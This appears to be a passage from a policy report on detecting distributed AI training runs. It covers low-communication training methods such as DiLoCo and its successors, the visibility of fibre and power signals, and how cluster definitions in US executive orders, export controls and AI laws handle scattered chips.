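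The batch size is the most important assumption. Epoch extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research suggesting that the useful batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, 5% of a step would be 14 milliseconds, which is less time than light takes to travel around the ring, so no amount of bandwidth could meet the target. Overlapping the exchange with computation could still hide most of the delay, but with almost no margin for faults or congestion.

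Epoch's cost estimate is probably too low. It omits the transceivers that convert electrical signals to light and back. At 800 gigabits per second each, every link would need 7,500 at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. The allowance for amplifiers, $500 to $1,000 per kilometre, also looks small for a cable with 120 fibre pairs. Even so, a network ten times as expensive would add less than 5% to the cost of construction and less than 2% to the combined cost of buildings and chips.

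The design also does not account for faults, even though every training step depends on all 23 sites and the links between them. Epoch assumes that coordination within each site, which is already difficult, has been solved. Its calculation is strong evidence that distance and cost do not prevent such a run, but weaker evidence that the run would finish in 105 days.

### Why developers still prefer one campus

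A developer with enough power in one place has good reasons to build there. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software that schedules work, saves progress and keeps copies of the model synchronized. Building in several states means dealing with separate permits, regulators and labour markets. Epoch AI also points out that a single campus can use any training method that works across distant sites, and that future methods needing more communication might work only on a single campus.

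Limits on power supply favour spreading training across several campuses. Grid companies in the United States take over 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, and utilities hesitate to build for a single very large customer that might fail. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. By contrast, a study that Epoch cites found 76 gigawatts of spare grid capacity for data centres if they reduce their load for 22 hours a year.

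Epoch expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site and to split a training run across sites only when they must. It predicts single sites of up to about a gigawatt. For clusters above 10 gigawatts, it expects companies to prefer several linked sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

Companies have linked campuses well before reaching 10 gigawatts. Fairwater Atlanta had 636 megawatts of IT power in late 2026, but Microsoft said limits on land and power already required it to spread the work across sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes the same shift at Google, Cisco and Marvell, with delay and congestion as the remaining technical problems. This is consistent with Epoch's forecast about training runs, because a company may install a link years before it trains a frontier model over it.

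### Assessing the group of sites

The largest of Epoch's 23 sites has 779 megawatts, so an observer who measured it perfectly and ignored the others would underestimate the developer's capacity 13-fold. Grouping neighbouring sites barely reduces this error. In two cases, a pair of power stations is within about a kilometre of each other, so Epoch's database would count each pair as one data centre, but the larger pair would have only 9% of the total.

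Each site would still be hard to miss. The smallest, at about 300 megawatts, would hold 110,000 chips, or around 275,000 H100-equivalents, well above the threshold of 100,000 in the earlier false-alarm calculation. Epoch also considered splitting training across more than 1,000 sites, and concluded that such runs would need different methods and would have little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them".

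For sites that exist today, the error from looking at one site at a time is smaller but still large. Under the assumptions of the earlier 100,000-chip example, Fairwater Atlanta's 769,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2.3e27 FLOP in 100 days. Linking a second site of equal size would double that, minus a few per cent if the loss resembled the one in Nvidia's test. As a developer links more of its large sites, its largest possible training run gets closer to the limit set by its total compute.

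An observer therefore has to estimate the combined capacity of each group of sites that one developer could use together. The sites can differ in size and hardware generation. Patel and colleagues explain that a campus with 75,000 chips can take a batch three quarters the size of the one given to a partner campus with 100,000. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that joins different generations of supercomputers.

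In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argue that fears about tracking training runs split across several sites are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for a frontier run, even across several locations, and a government could follow their chip purchases. A customer might still divide a run among several cloud companies, and Heim and Pilz suggest that those companies should share information to detect this.

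A fast link between campuses is good evidence that a developer could train across them and weaker evidence that it is doing so. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the aim was to combine computing power for a large training job, but that the company would also use the network to generate data and serve users.

The link's capacity is more informative than its existence. In the same interview, a Microsoft executive described a network of one petabit per second between neighbouring Fairwater sites. By Cankaya's figures, 769,000 H100s serving text would send users about 2.3 terabits per second, less than 1/400 of that capacity, so serving text does not explain a petabit link. Copying data and saved models between sites might explain part of it, and a company may also install more capacity than it needs because adding fibre to an open trench is cheap.

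Sites that train one model synchronously should also pause together. If power records showed the loads of two linked sites rising and falling in step every few seconds, a joint run would be by far the most likely explanation. But Microsoft has already developed ways to smooth out these swings.

A fault that halts a joint run should stop both sites at once. Judging by the earlier Llama 3 figures, such stops could be long enough to appear in ordinary meter readings. In the Gemini 2.5 run, Google cut each interruption from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds by using software that continued training without the failed group of chips.

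### How visible the fibre is

The Transformer article argues that distributed training would need large fibre construction projects, which governments could easily track. Companies announce many of these projects. Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*, reports that the network company Zayo will build more than 8,000 miles of fibre in the United States, with Nvidia as an early customer. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion. Long routes also need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km, so a cable from Wisconsin to Atlanta would have at least ten.

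An observer who knows that a cable exists still can't tell who uses it or for what. Zayo will sell its other customers the capacity that Nvidia does not take. Fibre also runs alongside most major roads, railways and power lines, and a new cable for AI looks like any other.

Published fibre lengths can also mislead, because a company may count each strand in a cable separately. Zayo counts this way, and its network has 32 million "fiber miles" along only 224,000 miles of route. Microsoft says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for its AI network. If Microsoft counts the same way and its cables have as many strands on average as Zayo's, that fibre would cover about 840 miles of route, not much more than the distance from Wisconsin to Atlanta.

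A developer may be able to link campuses without laying new cable that an observer could find. Microsoft repurposed some fibre that it had acquired years earlier, and WhiteFiber used only existing cable. At WhiteFiber's measured speed, the 1.6 terabytes of gradients from a Llama-sized run would take 0.12 seconds to travel between two sites, or 2% of a six-second step. Two campuses could therefore train a model of that size together over existing cable.

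Training a larger model is more likely to require new cable. Epoch's design needs 120 pairs of fibre on every link, while Zayo's figures imply an average of about 70 pairs along its routes, including those already in use. A developer planning such a run would probably have to add cable along most of the ring, though it could pull some of that cable through existing ducts without digging.

Spare fibre is also harder to find outside the United States. Patel and colleagues note that large cloud companies sometimes have only two to four pairs in cities abroad, and that undersea cables often have only 8 to 12. New fibre between two AI campuses is therefore a stronger sign that they train models together in a country where spare fibre is scarce. An observer can usually treat sites on different continents as separate groups, as long as developers of very large models exchange full gradients at every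 step.

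## Training methods that need little communication

Developers can train one model at several distant sites without exchanging full gradients at every step. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their updates. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced the method with models of up to 400 million parameters. By 2026, volunteers had used a method derived from it to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The better such methods work for frontier models, the less an observer can conclude from a lack of fast links between an actor's sites.

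### DiLoCo step by step

A node in DiLoCo is a group of chips that holds a complete copy of the model. It can be a single server or a whole data centre, and the chips inside it communicate in the usual way over fast links.

1. Every node starts from the same copy of the model and gets its own share of the training data.
2. Each node trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others. It uses an ordinary optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters.
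3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The difference, called the outer gradient, sums up what the node has learned in H steps.
4. The nodes average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the shared starting copy. Every node takes over the result, and the next round begins.

With k nodes, one round is

Δ = (1/k) × sum over all nodes of (θ_old − θ_i)

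θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_i is the model that node i has reached after H steps. If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ, the new model would be the average of the nodes' models. Nesterov momentum worked better in the 2023 experiments. It carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so the model moves faster in directions that recur from round to round.

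The result differs from that of ordinary training. After the first local step, the nodes hold slightly different models, and each calculates gradients for its own. The models diverge until the end of the round, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned.

In the main experiment, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million parameters for 128 rounds of 500 steps, after 24,000 steps of ordinary training. The final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

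With 500 local steps, the nodes exchange data once for every 500 exchanges in ordinary training. In the earlier example of a Llama-sized run split between two cities, each exchange took almost 22 minutes and the chips were idle over 99% of the time. With DiLoCo, the chips would compute for 50 minutes between exchanges (500 steps of six seconds each) and be idle about 30% of the time.

### Smaller updates and less waiting

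The original DiLoCo still sends all the parameters at once, so the link between nodes is unused for most of a round and then overloaded. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed this in three ways.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments that synchronize at different times. If there are two fragments and each synchronizes every 100 local steps, the first synchronizes at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250, which halves the peak load on the link. The nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit and blend it in when it arrives. They send each value in an update in 4 bits instead of 32, but add the values up at full precision.

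In the two-city example, 4-bit updates alone would cut each exchange to under three minutes and idle time to about 5%. Overlapping the exchange with computation could remove most of the remaining idle time. In a simulation in the Streaming DiLoCo paper, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep chips busy 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, compared with 100 to 300 gigabits per second for ordinary data parallelism. The required speed barely rose with model size because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the exchange. The paper's training experiments used only two nodes and models of at most 4 billion parameters.

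Streaming also lowers the spikes that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used to distinguish their DiLoCo run from inference, because it spreads the same data over more of the round.

SparseLoCo, a later method, sends only the largest changes. It cuts each table of parameters into blocks of 4,096 values and picks the 64 that changed most. Each of these needs 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes

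64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, a saving of 146 times. A node stores the changes it has not sent and adds them to later updates, so they are delayed but mostly not lost. Combined with 30 local steps, this makes each node's updates about 4,400 times smaller than full gradients at every step.

All these versions make the nodes wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each node sends its fragments to a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer needs fragments from only a minimum number of nodes, usually one, and then waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to nodes that have processed more text and zero weight to failed nodes, which can rejoin later.

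In a test with chips of two generations running at different speeds, the average score on text tasks fell from 54.4 to 51.4 when the synchronizer went ahead with whichever node reported first. When the synchronizer waited briefly before going ahead, the score rose to 55.3, and no chips stood idle.

Decoupled DiLoCo is mainly meant to keep training running through hardware faults. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year on average, one fails every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, eight independent nodes did 88% of the work they would have done without faults. Ordinary training did 58%, even with software that let it continue without the failed chips. The real experiments used thousands of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the models scored about as well as those from ordinary training.

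*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the announcement of this work, reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centres can often get from existing connections. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization over the same distance.

Google has some of the best-linked campuses in the world and still develops these methods, to tolerate faults, reuse older chips and draw on spare capacity wherever it has some. Using DiLoCo therefore does not show that a developer is hiding anything.

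### What the savings cost

The bandwidth a run needs depends heavily on how much idle time its owner will accept. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated this relationship for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters). Their figures do not include 4-bit updates.

| Method | Link speed for chips to compute 50% of the time | Link speed for chips to compute 95% of the time |
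|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 324 Gbit/s | 687 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, 10 local steps | 49 Gbit/s | 391 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, 100 local steps | 4.3 Gbit/s | 72 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, 300 local steps | 1.7 Gbit/s | 28 Gbit/s |

A developer trying to get the most from expensive chips would want the speeds in the last column. An actor with chips to spare, if willing to waste half its computing time, could train with a small fraction of those speeds, so a slow link is weaker evidence against a training run by such an actor.

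In addition to the idle time, the model learns less from the same amount of computation. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight nodes that synchronized every 30 steps, tuning the settings separately for each case. With eight nodes, the loss was higher than in ordinary training by 3.9% for the smallest model, 1.7% for the 550-million-parameter model and 1.1% for the largest.

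The shrinking gap suggests that the method suits large models, but the models tested were far smaller than frontier models. With four nodes, the gap was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% at 10 billion, so it may have stopped shrinking. Charles and colleagues did not tune the settings of the two largest models directly, which makes those results harder to interpret. They trained no model above 2.4 billion parameters with eight nodes, and never used more than eight.

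A 1% difference in loss sounds negligible, but reducing loss takes a great deal of computation. In these experiments, the loss of ordinary training fell in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. The training data grew in step with N, so compute grew with N², and loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.048. Making up a gap of 1.1% therefore takes

1.011^(1/0.048) ≈ 1.25

times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) arrives at a higher figure of 1.5 for going from one node to eight. One reason is that DiLoCo with a single node did slightly better than ordinary training, so a comparison with that case gives a larger penalty (about 1.35 at 2.4 billion parameters). The penalty was also higher for smaller models.

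Epoch AI then extrapolates to 10,000 nodes. If each eightfold increase in the number of nodes brings a 1.5-fold penalty, the total penalty is 6-fold. With a 1.25-fold penalty, the total is 2.7-fold. Both estimates are little more than guesses. In the 2023 experiments, going from 16 nodes to 64 quadrupled the total computation but left perplexity almost unchanged. Ordinary training with a very large batch has the same problem, so DiLoCo was not necessarily the cause, but the result is a reason not to assume that more nodes always help.

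### Two runs over the internet

The largest public tests come from groups that pool chips from many owners. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes a model trained on servers in five countries with computing power from 30 providers. Sending updates at 8 bits per value, and only after every 100 local steps, cut communication 400-fold. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a training run that used SparseLoCo and let anyone with suitable hardware join. A validator tested participants' updates and rejected poor or copied ones.

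| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2024 | March 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | 6e22 FLOP | 4.8e23 FLOP |
| Largest number of nodes | 14, with 8 H100s each | 20, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Computing between exchanges | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Share of time spent computing | 83% across continents, 96% within the United States | 94.5% |

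Both models performed respectably for their size and budget. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used similar compute. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

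The Covenant-72B paper gives inconsistent figures for communication time and link speed. It reports 70 seconds per exchange on links limited to 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving. At the stated compression, each update is about 2 gigabytes. Sending one would take over two minutes, and receiving updates from all the other nodes would take around ten minutes. The times would roughly match if the speeds were in megabytes per second. The links would then be eight times as fast as the paper states, but still far slower than those inside a training cluster.

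Lidin and colleagues call their run, Covenant-72B, the largest of its kind. That claim is uncertain because Epoch AI's earlier estimates for such runs range up to 6e23 FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B used. These runs are far smaller than frontier training runs. Covenant-72B took about an eightieth of the compute of the largest Llama 3 model and a thousandth of Grok 4's. In 100 days, Colossus 2 could perform about 7,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B required.

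### Is bandwidth or the supply of chips the limit?

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that limited bandwidth will probably not stop training over the internet from reaching frontier scale, but that developers using this method are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach that scale this decade.

The argument starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only two simple ways of saving bandwidth. Shortening each value in an update to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times as large over the same links. The larger model would need proportionally more training data, so the run could use 64 times as much compute. Continuing to compute while exchanging updates would then double the model size and quadruple the compute.

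Together, these steps multiply INTELLECT-1's 6e22 FLOP by 256, to about 1.5e25. That is only 3% of Grok 4's training compute, so the improvements Epoch AI quantifies are not enough by themselves to reach the frontier. Faster links would close the gap. INTELLECT-1's links ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, and by the same reasoning, ten times the speed would allow a hundred times the compute. Volunteers at home, with upload speeds of around 60 megabits per second, cannot get such links, but companies that run data centres can. Epoch AI's conclusion about bandwidth is therefore stronger for an actor with its own sites than for the volunteer networks it set out to assess.

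The second part compares those networks with the largest earlier efforts to pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, peaked at 2.43e18 FLOP per second, enough for about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt AI site capable of 3e27 FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI infers that training over the internet could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times its present compute.

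The compute used for training with little communication has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the compute used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, so a thousandfold gap would close in five years. Epoch AI estimates that it would take five and a half years.

The trend is unlikely to last that long. At 20-fold a year, growth of 50 to 5,000 times would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years, not the three to six that Epoch AI gives. Even if internet training could grow 5,000-fold, it would reach that limit while still about 20 times behind the frontier. Growth may also have slowed already. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out 15 months later, a growth rate of about fivefold a year. At that rate, internet training would never catch up. Two runs are too few to establish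 a slower trend, but they don't support the 20-fold rate.

Gathering chips is hard for volunteers because they start with none, but a state or large company that already owns 100,000 chips does not have this problem. Low-communication methods change what such an actor could do with chips spread across many sites, even if no volunteer network ever gets near the frontier.

In the first example, 100 isolated sites with 1,000 chips each could train only separate models of about 3e24 FLOP. If they used DiLoCo to train one model together, they would perform up to 3e26 FLOP in 100 days. Extending Epoch AI's penalty to 100 nodes gives a factor of about 2.4, so the result would be as good as that of an ordinary run of 1.2e26 FLOP, which is 40 times what one site could do alone. An observer can no longer rule out this result, but the actor could not count on it because no one has published a test with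 nodes or models of that size.

However, each node must be large enough to hold a full copy of the model. The parameters and the state of an ordinary optimizer take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.9 terabytes for the largest Llama 3 model. That alone would fill the memory of about 60 H100s, and a larger model would need larger nodes. The company Pluralis has tried to avoid this by splitting the model between distant machines and compressing the intermediate results up to a hundredfold, but it has done so only for models of about 8 billion parameters.

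### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. In a common version, the model writes many answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Most of the chip time goes into writing the answers.

Generating a token takes only about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, because generation needs no backward pass. But a model generates its tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Developers also discard many answers. For example, if all the answers to a question get the same score, the model can't learn anything from them.

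*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) separated inference, in which the model generates answers, from training, in which the model is updated. Contributors' machines, some with consumer graphics cards, generated answers to mathematics and programming problems and sent them to a central group of trusted machines. The central machines updated the 32-billion-parameter model, and relay servers distributed the new version. According to Epoch AI, the contributors' machines did four times as much computing as the central ones, so about 80% of the run's compute went into inference.

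The arrangement works over slow links because contributors can keep writing answers with a version of the model that is a few steps old while the next one downloads. At 16 bits per parameter, each version is 64 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. The answers sent back are text and use very little capacity.

A site that does this work needs the same equipment as one that serves customers, and its chips run the same calculations, so neither the network nor readings from the chips would distinguish the two. Only the central machines exchange gradients, and in INTELLECT-2 they accounted for a fifth of the computing. An inspector with a meter on the site's connection might notice new versions of a model arriving much more often than they would at a commercial service, but an outsider without access would see an ordinary inference site.

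Transformer suggests that a shift towards reinforcement learning could remove the need for the large facilities and fibre projects that make distributed training easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher quoted in the article, cautions that this kind of training is still poorly understood. INTELLECT-2 also started from a model that another developer had pretrained. An actor that wanted a new frontier model would first have to pretrain one, which still involves either heavy network traffic or the losses of a low-communication method. Prime Intellect, which developed both INTELLECT models, trained their larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

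Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say how large a training run is. INTELLECT-2 is five times as large if the total includes the contributors' work as well as that of the central machines.

### What an observer can still count

The clearest effect of these methods is that a missing fast network becomes weaker evidence against training. In the earlier invented example, 10% of training sites and 85% of innocent ones lacked a fast network joining all their chips, so finding no such network lowered the chance of training from 10% to 1.3%. Suppose instead that half of all frontier runs used low-communication methods without a fast network. Then 55% of training sites would lack one, and finding none would lower the chance only to 6.7%. Finding a fast network would still raise the chance of training, but by less than before.

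In a May 2026 modelling study, Rahman found that thresholds on cluster size alone would not reliably catch distributed training, and recommended chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

Epoch AI estimates that spreading out a training run increases the number of chips it needs. A run that takes 100,000 chips in one cluster would take 150,000 across eight nodes to produce an equally good model in the same time. Extending the estimate to 100 nodes gives about 240,000, and idle time while nodes exchange data would add to both figures. This roughly 2.4-fold increase is close to the 2.3-fold increase in capacity that batch recycling requires in uranium enrichment.

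Total compute therefore becomes more informative relative to cluster configuration. Too little compute still rules out a frontier run with any method, but an owner of 250,000 chips might complete one even if the chips are scattered. Records of chip sales and ownership would give a better count of scattered chips than satellite surveys, which are more likely to miss small sites.

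## How laws and treaty proposals use cluster layout and chip counts

In October 2023, two weeks before Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, the United States adopted a legal definition of an AI computing cluster that covered only machines in a single data centre. Rules on AI hardware have since moved away from configuration. American export officials dropped a limit on link speed after a year, newer laws are based on the compute that goes into a model, and several treaty proposals would have inspectors track chips wherever they are.

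### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The duty fell on owners as well as developers, so Oracle would have had to report chips that OpenAI uses. The order set interim criteria, which the Commerce Department could later change:

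- The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second had to connect them "transitively", meaning that two machines counted as connected if a chain of such links joined them.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity had to be 1e20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order did not specify the precision of the arithmetic, so the equivalent number of H100s varies fourfold.

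| How one counts an H100's speed | Peak operations per second | H100s needed for 1e20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99e15 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98e15 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96e15 | 25,300 |

Sparsity lets the chip skip half of the multiplications if enough parameters are zero. It doubles the advertised speed, but developers seldom use it in large training runs. The cluster of about 24,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 would fall just below the threshold even at the highest speed in the table.

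A cluster of 101,000 H100s would perform 1e26 FLOP in about 33 days at 35% utilization. The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 1e26 operations, so the two thresholds were reasonably consistent. With the lowest chip count in the table, the same run would take more than four months.

Almost any site with enough chips to meet the capacity criterion would also have met the network criterion of 100 gigabits per second. H100 clusters commonly have 400 gigabits per second for each chip, and even the two small rented nodes in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment were linked at 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. The order did not specify whether the speed applied to each chip, each machine or the links between rooms.

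The single-site condition mattered more. A developer with 60,000 H100s on each of two linked campuses would have had no reportable cluster at 16-bit speed, even though the campuses together exceeded the threshold. It would still have had to report a large enough model, because that duty applied wherever the training took place. Under the order's interim criteria for American cloud companies, however, a company had to report a foreign customer's training run only if the run exceeded 1e26 operations and took place on a cluster of the defined kind. The customer could have avoided the report by splitting the run between two data centres.

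The Commerce Department proposed a revised definition in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second, still below the usual speed in an H100 cluster, and dropped the single-site condition. It excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers do. The capacity threshold would then have been 50,500 to 101,000 H100s. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had and what they planned for the next six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

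Without the single-site condition, the definition would have covered linked campuses. The 83 km link that WhiteFiber tested is about 370 times as fast as the definition required. Sites that train together using low-communication methods could still have fallen outside it, because those methods can work over links of a few gigabits per second.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never put the proposed rule into force. California's legislature had passed a safety bill, SB 1047, with a similar definition that also lacked the single-site condition, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

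At 16-bit speed, the order's threshold is almost the same as the one in the earlier false-alarm calculation, so most clusters above it would not be doing a final training run at any given moment. This matters less when the threshold triggers a reporting duty than when it supports an accusation, because an innocent operator only has to fill in a form, and the government can then ask what the cluster is for.

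### Link speed in chip export rules

Export officials applied a configuration criterion to the chip itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached two limits at once. It had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out ordinary memory. It also had to reach a performance score of 4,800, where

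score = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and has links of 600 gigabytes per second, so it narrowly reached both limits.

Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower NVLink connections.

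| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Score | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Above the 2022 limits | Above the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | no | no |

The H800 could do more than three times as much arithmetic per second as the A100, which Nvidia could no longer sell to China without a licence. The H800's slower links between chips mattered mainly for tensor parallelism, because separate network cards join servers into a large cluster, and buyers could still use fast ones.

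Buyers also adapted. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, saved enough memory to do without tensor parallelism. By the usual rule, the run took about 3.3e24 FLOP (six times 37 billion active parameters times 14.8 trillion tokens), less than a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. DeepSeek thus showed that a developer could work around the H800's slower links in a run of that size, but not that 100,000 H800s could train a model as efficiently as 100,000 H100s.

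In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its rule in response to comments on the first version. The new criteria had no limit on link speed. As Scher and Thiergart summarise them, they depended on total performance, performance density and whether the maker marketed the chip for data centres. Performance density is total performance divided by the chip's area, so a maker could not avoid the limits simply by selling a large chip as several small ones. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits.

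Nvidia then designed the H20, which had the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink but only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. Its score of 2,368 was just under 2,400, where a lighter set of restrictions began. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. This brought link speed back into the controls through a letter to one company. The government later agreed to license some H20 sales.

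Sellers designed chips to meet both kinds of limit, with very different effects on buyers. A seller can get below a limit on link speed by disabling some of the links, and the buyer then needs no more chips than before to reach a given peak speed. To stay below a limit on arithmetic, the seller has to reduce the computing speed that the rule aims to restrict. A buyer would need 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s for the same peak speed at 16 bits.

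Before the first rule in October 2022, a data-centre chip with slow links was probably a cheaper product for lighter work. Afterwards, slow links in a Chinese cluster might show only that Nvidia had designed the chip to comply. A configuration threshold is therefore less useful as evidence once sellers know it, unless complying makes frontier training much harder. Limits on interconnect between nodes, discussed earlier, are meant to do that.

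In January 2025, US export officials issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have given many countries an allowance of chips with a combined performance score of 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027. This equals about 50,000 H100s, and the limit applied regardless of how a country arranged them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

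### A supercomputer defined by its volume

The 2022 rule also restricted exports for use in any "supercomputer" in China, which it defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops (1e17 FLOP per second) of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume is about 1,180 cubic metres, enough for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

An H100 can reach about 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, so about 1,500 of them would meet the definition. At 16 chips per rack, they would fill 93 racks. An operator could avoid the definition, at least on paper, by giving each rack about 450 cubic feet of space. The cables would be longer, but the cluster would have the same number of chips and could run the same work.

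The rule targeted supercomputers for nuclear weapons design and other military work, which often need 64-bit arithmetic. AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a chip maker could cut 64-bit performance without making the chip worse for training. The volume criterion measures how concentrated the computing power is, but not how fast the network is. A frontier cluster would meet it many times over, and so would a much smaller cluster that serves a chatbot.

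The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its new controls on chips to add 1,600 licence applications a year. It expected only five from the section that covered both the supercomputer test and equipment for chip factories. Many exports for a supercomputer already needed a licence because of the chips themselves, so the low figure does not mean officials expected only five such exports.

### Laws that count the compute in a model

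The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 set thresholds based on training compute, not cluster configuration or the number of chips a company owns. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

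A developer cannot get below these thresholds by splitting a run across 20 sites, or into several shorter runs that each continue from the last saved model, because either way it counts as a single run. The laws also don't have to specify which chips, links or buildings matter, so new hardware does not make their definitions obsolete.

Only the developer knows how much compute went into a training run, so outsiders have to estimate it from the hardware. A regulator can demand a company's records and punish false statements, but a foreign government cannot. An agreement between rival states therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's own figures.

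### The argument for tracking chips

Treaty proposals have to allow for states that hide their work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a study of ten ways to check compliance, treats unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres as separate violations. It groups the methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules about hardware.

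Scher and Thiergart argue that inspections should focus mainly on chips. They first argue that a ban would change where training happens. Developers otherwise have good reasons to train at a few large sites, but a state trying to cheat would avoid those sites and spread a covert run over many small ones. Today's large clusters are therefore a poor guide to what a violation would look like.

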